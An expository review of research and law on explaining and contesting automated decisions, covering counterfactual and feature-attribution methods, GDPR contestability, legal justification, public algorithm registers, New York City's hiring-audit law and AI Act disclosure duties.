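Explanations seem useful for challenging a decision because they can reveal when it is absurd. In one experiment, a decision tree trained on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records refused an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also indicated that requesting a larger loan improved the applicant's chances. Most people would expect a larger loan to be riskier, and would expect two nearly identical applications to receive the same answer.

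Even so, this does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications should receive the same answer, the bank has decided one of them wrongly, but the mistake may be the approval. In a counterexample much like one in the paper, the bank requires a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant has a 20% chance, and the bank rightly refuses her. Another has a 26% chance, but the model overestimates it at 52% and the bank approves him. The counterfactual that compares them reveals an error, but correcting it would mean refusing him too.

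A slope in the wrong direction proves less. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, such a slope shows that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, but every nearby decision may still be correct. The researchers reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. An anchor that contradicts a sound rule of thumb can show that some nearby applicant received the wrong decision, but not that this applicant did.

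These are proofs, so they hold even though the credit model was poor. The tree was right about 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A bank would not use such a model, and a better one might well produce fewer absurdities. The proofs also assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, which it often is not. For instance, a model that marks down a very high income may be right, because such an income can go with unstable self-employment.

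### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case.

The most straightforward evidence is a mistake in her data. Suppose the refused applicant owes €12,000 but the bank recorded €20,000. With the correct figure, the toy network gives her a score of 1.4 and approves her. The bank could dispute this evidence only by denying that its own model is reliable. To use it, she has to see the data the bank used and learn what the model would do with the corrected figure. The researchers would let her query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs.

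A second possibility is that equally good models give different results for her. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers used as starting weights, can produce models that perform equally well overall but differ on individual cases. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The bank must draw the models without looking at her data, because otherwise it could select a set that agrees with its decision.

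This is a good reason to review her case, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal in this example, since most of the models give the same result. The disagreement may only mean that she is close to the threshold, where some errors are unavoidable. It would be more troubling if some models rated her very safe and others very risky, because the bank would then know little about applicants like her.

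A loan applicant may also have evidence that the model never received, such as a signed contract for a better job. The researchers compare this with a student accused of cheating, who can show a professor earlier drafts or a document's version history. They prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with additional evidence than without it. But the bank probably has no model that accepts job contracts as an input, so a person has to judge how much the contract matters, and the applicant has to persuade that person.

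The researchers argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all of this evidence. That reading is convincing for additional evidence, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view, and for the data itself, which people have a right to access. It is more doubtful for the disagreement among models. Under the preamble, companies should minimise the risk of errors, but nothing in the regulation plainly requires a bank to train models it does not intend to use. The researchers concede that their proposals would be costly and could expose proprietary information, but reply that without such evidence the right to contest could become meaningless.

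### Choosing the right counterfactual

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are slightly more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they demand less of them. They distinguish evidence enough to overturn a decision from evidence enough to trigger a review, and adopt the second standard, which requires the applicant to show only a serious possibility of error. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require even that before someone contests a decision; the strength of the evidence mainly affects whether the challenge succeeds.

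Under this standard, a rejected candidate has strong grounds for a challenge if a counterfactual shows that the employer's model would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged. This holds even if another year of experience would also have been enough, and even if the program counts the extra year as the smaller change. Counterfactuals for recourse have to concern things a person can change, so a company that sends only the most actionable advice will tend to leave out evidence of discrimination, which tends to concern things a person can't change, such as race or age.

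Sending more counterfactual explanations is not a simple solution. A model might still reject a non-white woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, an investigator therefore has to test combinations of changes too. If each protected characteristic has one alternative value, there are seven combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

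Sometimes the person affected also needs knowledge that the explanation does not provide. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Besides learning that a better test result would have got him an interview, he had to connect the result with his disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work, which he could do with earlier job reports. In a medical case they invented, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the usual pattern does not apply to him.

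Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, an explanation that mentions the ratio may reveal the mistake, but one about length of employment will not. Showing the applicant her file and asking her to check it is cheaper and more reliable.

Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model several times, with help from case workers who know the law, the field and the system. The company would then no longer choose the counterfactual. This would cost money, and unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Huang and Grote leave open how many questions are enough and how much a company should have to pay.

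### What legal experts made of the explanations

The difficulties so far concern what an explanation can prove. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, tested whether legal experts could use such explanations. They approached about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of credit refusals by a model that was right about 82% of the time.

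Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the whole model, and each expert also saw two of three explanations of an individual refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They were most critical of the chart of the whole model, which one suspected was misleading. Opinions on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the rest. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but did not see how anyone would use them to assess the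 risk of discrimination. This contrast is close to the distinction between recourse and contestability.

Each expert judged the explanations for two customers whom the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two cases. This fits the argument that such methods describe how a model behaves without showing whether it was right, but the study is too small to establish it. Only six people assessed the counterfactuals and four assessed LORE, and none took part as an ordinary bank customer. The researchers also assumed that the bank would explain honestly, so the study does not address Bordt's objection.

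Lawyers in other fields have had similar trouble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites tax lawyers who found technical explanations completely unlike their usual material. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) describes a comparable conflict over software that classifies the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most work on explainable AI concentrates on technical measures rather than compliance with regulation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect the two. A legal expert translated the Act's duties into requirements for how faithful an explanation is to the model, how stable it is and how complex it is. The researchers then ranked methods by how well they met those requirements. They left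 out how to present an explanation to its recipient because they considered this heavily dependent on context. Such a ranking can help a company choose a method, but the experts in State's study would still have struggled with the charts.

Several of them asked for plain text instead. A language model can easily turn SHAP values into a letter, but this introduces another source of error. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* had five language models write explanations of unfavourable outcomes in credit, employment and education, and compared them across social groups. It traced disparities to the applicants' data, to the disclosure of a protected characteristic, or to the characteristic itself. A bank that used such letters would have to test them for bias as well as its decisions.

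### The case for using these methods

Defenders of explanation have long argued that the law's demands can be met. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, found that AI systems could generally provide the level of explanation the law then required of people, though sometimes at considerable cost. Methods such as LIME and SHAP make this claim more plausible because they work on almost any model.

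Counterfactuals have advantages, which Huang and Grote acknowledge despite their criticisms. A single counterfactual takes little computation, can be produced without looking inside the model, and uses a kind of reasoning that people develop in childhood. It is also easy to check. If the bank says that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt of €13,333, a regulator can enter that figure and see whether the model approves the loan. Checking a Shapley value requires knowing the baseline, which is a good reason to make companies disclose it. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks counterfactuals might be useful in the way the Court of Justice hinted at in CK's case.

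For someone who just wants a loan next year, a counterfactual may be the most useful explanation. It needs care, though, because inputs affect one another. If the refused applicant borrows €5,000 for a course that will raise her salary, her larger debt means she will need to earn €35,000 more rather than €20,000 more.

Feature attribution is easier to justify when the reader is the person making the decision. Fresz and colleagues discuss company directors, who can be personally liable for careless decisions. Under a 2011 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a director who relies on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible, which includes looking for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions. Legal scholars generally apply the same rule to advice from AI. Fresz and colleagues think SHAP is among the simplest aids to such a check, preferably alongside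 a second method, because neither is guaranteed to be correct. A director has good reason to want an accurate explanation and can ask for another if the first looks odd.

They doubt that counterfactuals alone are enough for people affected by a decision, and suggest combining several types of explanation. In the toy case, the bank could send the applicant a letter stating which income and debt it had recorded, that a change in debt matters three times as much as an equal change in income for someone in her position, and that she would have succeeded if she had owed €6,667 less or earned €20,000 more. It could also invite her to correct the figures, send further evidence and name a few alternatives for the bank to test. She could understand the letter without training and act on it. If she objected that the bank was wrong to give debt so much weight, the bank would have to answer with an argument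 about lending, which none of these methods can produce.

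## Does explaining an output justify the decision?

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have lent to her if she had lived in a different postcode. A regulator reruns the model with the other postcode and the model approves the loan, so the explanation is accurate. It identifies what caused the model's output but gives her no reason to accept the refusal. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that lending rules allowed it to refuse her and that the facts of her case satisfied those rules.

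In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the score used gender, age, language and place of residence, and the company did not assess his own finances. In March 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled that this was direct multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company replied that no outside body should define its credit criteria.

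The country's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to someone who had complained (EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). An accurate list of factors and weights might have satisfied the ombudsman, but it would also have been evidence of the discrimination that the tribunal had prohibited. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, says a bank may use a prohibited criterion only if the law provides a justification for it.

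A decision can also be justified when nobody knows what caused the output. If the law bars lending to children, a bank may refuse a 12-year-old regardless of what its model calculated. The cause doesn't matter here only because the law leaves the bank no choice. When a lender has discretion, the cause does matter, because offering an acceptable reason does not excuse a refusal that the lender actually based on the applicant's sex.

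### Simple rules that make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that people conflate two complaints about learned models. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out what it will do with a given input. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rules but cannot see why they should hold.

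They link inscrutability to four mathematical properties. A model is easier to follow if it is linear (equal changes in an input always have equal effects), monotonic (more of an input always pushes the output in the same direction), continuous (the output never jumps) and low-dimensional (it has few inputs). The two-unit network from the earlier sections lacks only linearity. It has two inputs, its score never jumps, extra income never lowers the score and extra debt never raises it. A deep network with hundreds of inputs can lack most of these properties.

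A one-line rule can still be nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could use this to explain a rejection in one sentence, but the applicant would still not know why her browser should matter, or whether it stood in for something the employer is not allowed to consider.

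People tend to judge the rules a model learns by whether they can think of a plausible reason for them. This works well for obvious mistakes. One medical model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knew about asthma could see that something was wrong, and in fact these patients had reached hospital earlier and received more intensive treatment. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, a doctor would have found the rule much harder to judge.

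Stories about why a model behaves as it does can also mislead. Researchers found that an image model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems a natural mistake because wolves live in snowy places. Selbst and Barocas both remembered this finding while writing their article, but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

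For this reason, they oppose limiting models to factors that make intuitive sense. They want developers to document the reasons for a model's design, including its purpose, the rejected alternatives, the constraints and how staff use the output. Much of what makes a decision defensible lies outside the model. For example, a lender could use the same forecast of default to turn away risky applicants, to send borderline cases to a loan officer, or to find people in poor districts who would accept an excessive interest rate.

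Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and disadvantages black applicants. Asked why the data are relevant, the lender's engineer can only say that they predicted default. Under a rule that required an intuitive link, the lender would lose. With good records, the engineer might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without the data, and that including them *reduced* the racial gap. Or the records might show that more intuitive data would have worked equally well but cost too much, which is a weaker defence. (Such a claim has been harder to bring since the CFPB removed the effects test for discrimination in 2026.)

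Such records justify the model better than they justify any one decision, because a careful team can build a good model that still misjudges a particular applicant. Selbst and Barocas also accept that some models will remain hard to evaluate even with full documentation.

### Should the right to an explanation include a justification?

Łukasz Górski, a researcher in Poland, thinks European law should be read to require more. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, he argues that a lender can formally comply with its duty to explain by sending a customer weights and formulas that leave her no better able to protect her interests. He calls this a "regulatory fiction". On his reading, the right to an explanation of a credit decision includes a legal justification that states the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision.

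Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to justify a ruling but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to it. Under Polish law, a judge may consult an expert, but the expert's opinion does not bind the court, and the judge cannot justify the ruling simply by saying that an expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

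The legal texts give Górski some support. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. European guidelines on automated decisions tell companies to say why they consider the data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision, and a list of causes would do neither. But neither text clearly requires a lender to show that the refusal was right. In CK's case the Court of Justice asked for the "procedure and principles actually applied", which is a description of what happened. Górski acknowledges that some people call broad readings like his "creative", and his argument is more convincing as a proposal for reform than as a reading of current law. Canada's directive on automated decisions shows that a government can explicitly ask for a justification.

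The proposal also carries the risk that a bank could refuse someone because of her postcode and then write her a sensible letter about her debt, since the justification may differ from the process that produced the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models invent facts. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that this use of language models may produce persuasive reasons that do not reflect how the system works. Someone therefore has to test the letter against the model that made the decision, as an investigator would test a model's own written reasoning.

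### Can a deployer justify a decision without understanding the model?

Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, doubts that technical explanations can ever justify a decision. Legal explanations require causes that people can understand and norms that make the decision right, and he argues that most machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. A benefits officer can say that the law excludes anyone above a certain income and that the applicant's income is above it. A learned weight reflects only that people with some feature defaulted more often in the past. A counterfactual adds another fact about the model, but neither supplies a norm. Engelfriet accepts that explanations can help auditors, but considers them an insufficient legal basis for accountability.

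His point about norms is stronger than his point about causes. The law often accepts mere correlation. American lenders can refuse people because of their length of residence without proving that moving house causes default. Even when a factor does affect repayment, the law may forbid lenders to use it. Analyzing the model cannot show whether a lender may use a factor, because that depends on the law.

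The deployer of a model can often justify a decision, but how much it needs to know about the model depends on what the law requires. If a statute fixes an income limit for a benefit, an agency can justify refusing an applicant by showing that her income exceeds the limit, without knowing anything about the model that flagged her.

A bank with discretion over its lending has more to defend, because it has to show that its model predicts repayment well, that the data are relevant and that the cut-off is reasonable. Test results can establish much of this even if nobody understands the model's weights. To show that no forbidden factor decided the case, the bank also has to experiment with the model's inputs, as a regulator would.

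Sentencing is harder, because a judge must give her own reasons. If she relies on a risk score, she should be able to say what it added to the other evidence. Górski notes that the American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS in Eric Loomis's case partly because the judge had separate grounds for the sentence. If the score had been the only ground, nobody could have defended the sentence without knowing what the score measured.

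The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of an authority treating a score as a justification. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) reports that the tax authority's model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, and that the authority told families it suspected to repay their benefits. If the model had been sound, a high score might have been a reason to open a file. But demanding repayment required evidence that the family had broken the rules, which even a perfect explanation of the score would not have supplied.

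### Do people face a lower standard?

Some researchers object that this debate rests on too favourable a view of human decision-makers. The reasons people give do not reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and people are often wrong about their own motives. A loan officer may take a dislike to a scruffy applicant within seconds, then sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for refusing the loan. Research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

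In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Critics consider this requirement a double standard, and a harmful one if it blocks a system that would decide better than people do.

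Some scholars support a right to an explanation but want it to give the kind of reasons people ordinarily give for their actions. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, it helps to know that she is saving for a house, while a record of her brain activity would be useless. For a model, the equivalent would be a statement of which factors counted and how much, or of what would have changed the result. In their view, the strictness of the requirement should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

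One reply is that an official can be asked why she treated two similar families differently, and her answer commits her to applying the same reasons to the next family. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) accordingly links explanation rights in court to the values of contestation. Questioning a person is a better way to get reasons than rerunning a model with altered inputs, though rerunning the model is better for finding causes.

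People also have duties, and an official who ignores the evidence can lose her job. The objectors are right that a machine needs no such threat, because it has no selfish motives to restrain. But the companies that build and use it do have such motives, as Volkswagen's emissions software showed, so the duty to justify a decision has to rest with them.

The most persuasive reply is that one algorithm can repeat the same error across many institutions. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank buys the same score, she will face the same error at each one. The objectors point out that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country. However, the court publishes its reasons, so lawyers can find and challenge mistakes, whereas a bad weight in a credit model may go unnoticed for years. If the standard should rise with the stakes, as the objectors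 themselves propose, widely used systems should meet a high standard.

The objection is a good answer to people who demand to see inside the model, but it is much weaker against a demand for justification, because human officials already have to justify their decisions. The objectors compare a list of weighted factors to a judge's remarks on sentence, but a judge must also be able to show that the law lets her count each factor. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A benefits claimant who has the correct income figure, the legal limit and a right of appeal may indeed gain little from an explanation of how the software works.

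### Checking reasons against the law

Some researchers are trying to build legal reasoning into the explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri favour computational argumentation, in which a program represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack or defend one another. Suppose an agency argues that a household's income is over the limit for food assistance. The household replies that the limit does not apply because an elderly grandmother lives there, and the agency answers that she moved out in March. If that last claim stands, it defeats the household's reply and the agency's first argument succeeds.

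An explanation in this form shows the household what it needs to prove, which in this case is where the grandmother lives. It suits law because legal rules have exceptions, and a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound before. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real judicial settings among the work still to do. When a neural network makes the decision, though, a program that constructs arguments afterwards may produce a good case for an output that had some other cause.

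*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks the reasons agencies give for their decisions, and applies it to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's regulations and the reason in the agency's notice into logical rules. A separate program, called a solver, then checks whether the rules, the facts, the stated reason and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it identifies the provisions involved in the conflict.

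In one case, a man who lived alone in San Diego earned $728.11 a month at a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The county stopped his food assistance because his income was too high, and the solver found the decision consistent with the regulations. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the provision on income limits.

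They repeated this with 50 cases from a public register of appeals, ten for each of five subjects, checking each case once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98% of these correctly. It was worse at naming the right provision, scoring 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong provisions.

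The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the contradictions were easy to spot. Any attentive reader would notice that excessive income is no reason to *approve* a claim. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that their method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable to people, but reversing the outcome does not test this. A harder test would include errors such as a missed exception, an outdated limit or wages counted twice. The San Diego case suggests why such errors are harder to catch. The hearing record gives an ordinary income limit of $1,354 and a higher one of $2,082 for certain households, and the researchers' worked example uses only the higher figure. The man's income exceeded both, but the choice of limit could decide the case for someone with $1,800 a month.

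Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say the system tests whether a reason is legally coherent and cannot tell whether the decision was correct. It also cannot handle rules that call for discretion. But an agency could use a better-tested version to catch defective notices before sending them, whether a caseworker, a simple program or a neural network had made the decision. It would be less useful to the woman whose bank refused her a loan over her debt, because no statute sets a debt limit for loans the way benefits law sets an income limit for claims.

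## Does disclosure make anyone accountable?

A letter of reasons reaches only one person, but lawmakers also make organisations publish information about their systems for anyone to read, expecting publicity to keep them honest. This works only if the information is true and relevant, and a competent reader sees it and can act on it, for example by suing, complaining to a regulator or writing a newspaper story. Ignoring that reader must also have consequences for the organisation, so that it has to respond.

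Suppose a city's benefits office publishes the error rates of a program that selects claimants for fraud checks. A statistician at a local charity notices that the program wrongly flags single mothers three times as often as other claimants. She tells the city council, which summons the head of the office and can cut the program's funding. She could find the problem because the office published error rates and not just a paragraph about the program's purpose, and her discovery mattered because the council has power over the office. The council is a forum in Bovens's sense, and publishing the figures did not create it.

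### Where the chain breaks

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. One is that a company that has to open its records can release so many, by accident or on purpose, that nobody finds the important ones. Another is that disclosure goes out of date. Even someone with a system's source code, training data and test data has only a snapshot if the system keeps learning or its owner keeps adjusting it.

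Disclosure also leaves individuals to find, interpret and judge the information, and they may lack the time to do so or anything to compare it with. Even full access to a system may not reveal why it failed. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could see the whole system could not say precisely where the problem lay.

Exposure may also have no effect on a company that can tolerate it. Ananny and Crawford's example is the data broker industry, which buys and sells personal information and has so far withstood calls for openness. Once a fact about someone enters that market, its source is difficult and often impossible to trace, so a person who objects does not know whom to confront. If misconduct continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

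Ananny and Crawford argue that investigators should look across a system, examining the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. Because they rely on examples and theory, they can explain how disclosure can fail but not how often it does.

In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning informed people who are willing to question it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people trusted the model because it was open, and so challenged its results less.

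Expert reviewers may fail to question assumptions they share with a model's developers. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model. For the same reason, it was unlikely to ask whether that type was the right one. Even the people who worked on Pensim2 did not understand all of it, and one developer had "no idea" how some of its parameters had come about.

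These examples come from fieldwork on eight cases in government and the analytics industry, and the claim about the 2050 Calculator depends on its developers' impressions, but the general point is hard to dispute. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) defines transparency itself as a relation in which the recipient's understanding matters as much as the sender's openness.

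### Public registers of government algorithms

A register is a public database in which authorities describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and one count listed 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024.

Germany has no national register, but it has several platforms that publish information about AI systems. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited the two main ones in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* They turned the goals of AlgorithmWatch's detailed 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists. Using only what any visitor could see, they marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, not fulfilled or impossible to check from outside.

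One platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), describes itself as the central AI transparency register for the federal administration. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 more that authorities were planning or retiring. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, which mainly promotes research and innovation, listed 1,305 projects.

Both did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose, but much worse on risk. Plattform Lernende Systeme published nothing about risk, and the marketplace gave some systems a risk category without further details. The marketplace's fields for the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data, were empty without explanation for every system the researchers analysed. The Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police had no entries, despite credible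 reports that German law enforcement uses AI. Visitors could send feedback about the platform as a whole, but had no clear way to link it to a particular system.

The audit's scores need to be interpreted with some care because every item counts equally, so a missing logo lowers a score as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. It is also a little unfair to fault a research platform for not being a register, though less so to fault the marketplace, which calls itself one.

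Peljto and colleagues examined what the platforms contained but not who read them. The Netherlands has better evidence on readers. Its national register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. By April 2026 it had more than 1,300 from over 500 organisations, according to NL Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year.

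Those figures show growth, but judging whether the register is complete requires knowing how many algorithms exist. For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations and counted 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% were in the register. That figure overstates the gap, because 167 of the systems were experiments and about two-thirds mainly supported internal work with no direct effect on the public. However, the organisations assessed their own risks, and the auditor warned that they had an incentive to call a system low-risk. For 35% of the systems in use, they also did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, so they could not have disclosed this in the register.

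Disclosure by local governments also had large gaps. When the register held about 1,000 algorithms, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities had registered none, and that almost all entries lacked a fundamental rights assessment (Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*). In June 2025, officials advised the responsible minister that a legal duty to register would slow the work down and require a costly supervisor. In October 2026, entries were still incomplete and algorithms that municipalities buy from suppliers were being overlooked, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026).

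The government had asked early on what users thought of the register. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a researcher interviewed 50 people and watched them click through the site. Just over half thought it worked well. But many could not find the page listing the algorithms without the researcher's help, and a search for *parkeer* ("park") returned results while a search for *parkeren* ("to park") returned none. Participants pointed out that someone with a complaint usually knows which organisation she is dealing with but not what its algorithm is called. Their most common request was for fewer empty and badly completed fields. Only four of the 43 conversations were with ordinary citizens. Since the researcher sought the participants out, the study does not show how many people would visit the site unprompted. Some of the faults may have been fixed since.

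Disclosure was no more useful to professional readers. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. Public bodies disclosed selectively, and neither the authorities nor the watchdogs found the register useful. Many of those who are supposed to supervise public bodies could not have done much with better entries anyway. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that local councillors doubted their own knowledge of AI, and that only a few local audit bodies looked into AI systems, and did so sporadically. Each problem makes the other worse, since an overstretched auditor has little reason to learn to read entries that leave out the risks.

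The United Kingdom has made its register of algorithmic tools compulsory for central government. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, public bodies fill in a template explaining how and why they use a tool. The records cover a system that suggests guidance to Britons in difficulty abroad, the supercomputer used for weather forecasts, and a program that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit (Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, put the number of records at 125 in 2026.

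The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. The service calls this "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms, but it excludes arm's-length bodies, which carry out much of the state's work at some distance from ministers, and any tool that a department failed to identify. In March 2026 the service also evaluated whether the records increased public understanding and trust, by its own description by analysing the records themselves. This can show whether a record is clearly written, but not whether anyone has read it.

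### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

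The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to read the figure and bring a case.

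Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law does not cover the tools they use. It applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters treat a ranking as one factor among several can therefore decide that it is exempt, and it does not have to tell anyone. The remaining employers may be breaking the law. The researchers could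 not tell these cases apart from the employers' websites, so they described what they found as "null compliance" rather than as violations.

The city could remove much of this ambiguity by making every large employer state whether it uses a screening tool and, if it claims to be exempt, why. A missing statement would then be a breach that any applicant could spot.

Later official reviews suggest that employers that disclose nothing are often breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relies mainly on complaints. The department had received two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because people rarely know that a program has screened them out. Complaining was also difficult, as three-quarters of the auditors' test calls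 to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, so the difference must lie largely in how the reviewers read the evidence. A forum with the power to fine can still lack the skill or the will to detect violations.

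### What makers of general-purpose models must disclose

Companies build general-purpose models, such as large language models, into their products, often without having developed the models themselves. An employer's tool for screening job applicants may run on a model from a company the employer has never dealt with. Neither the applicant nor the employer then knows what data the model was trained on or how its maker tested it.

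Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. All providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, although those with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.

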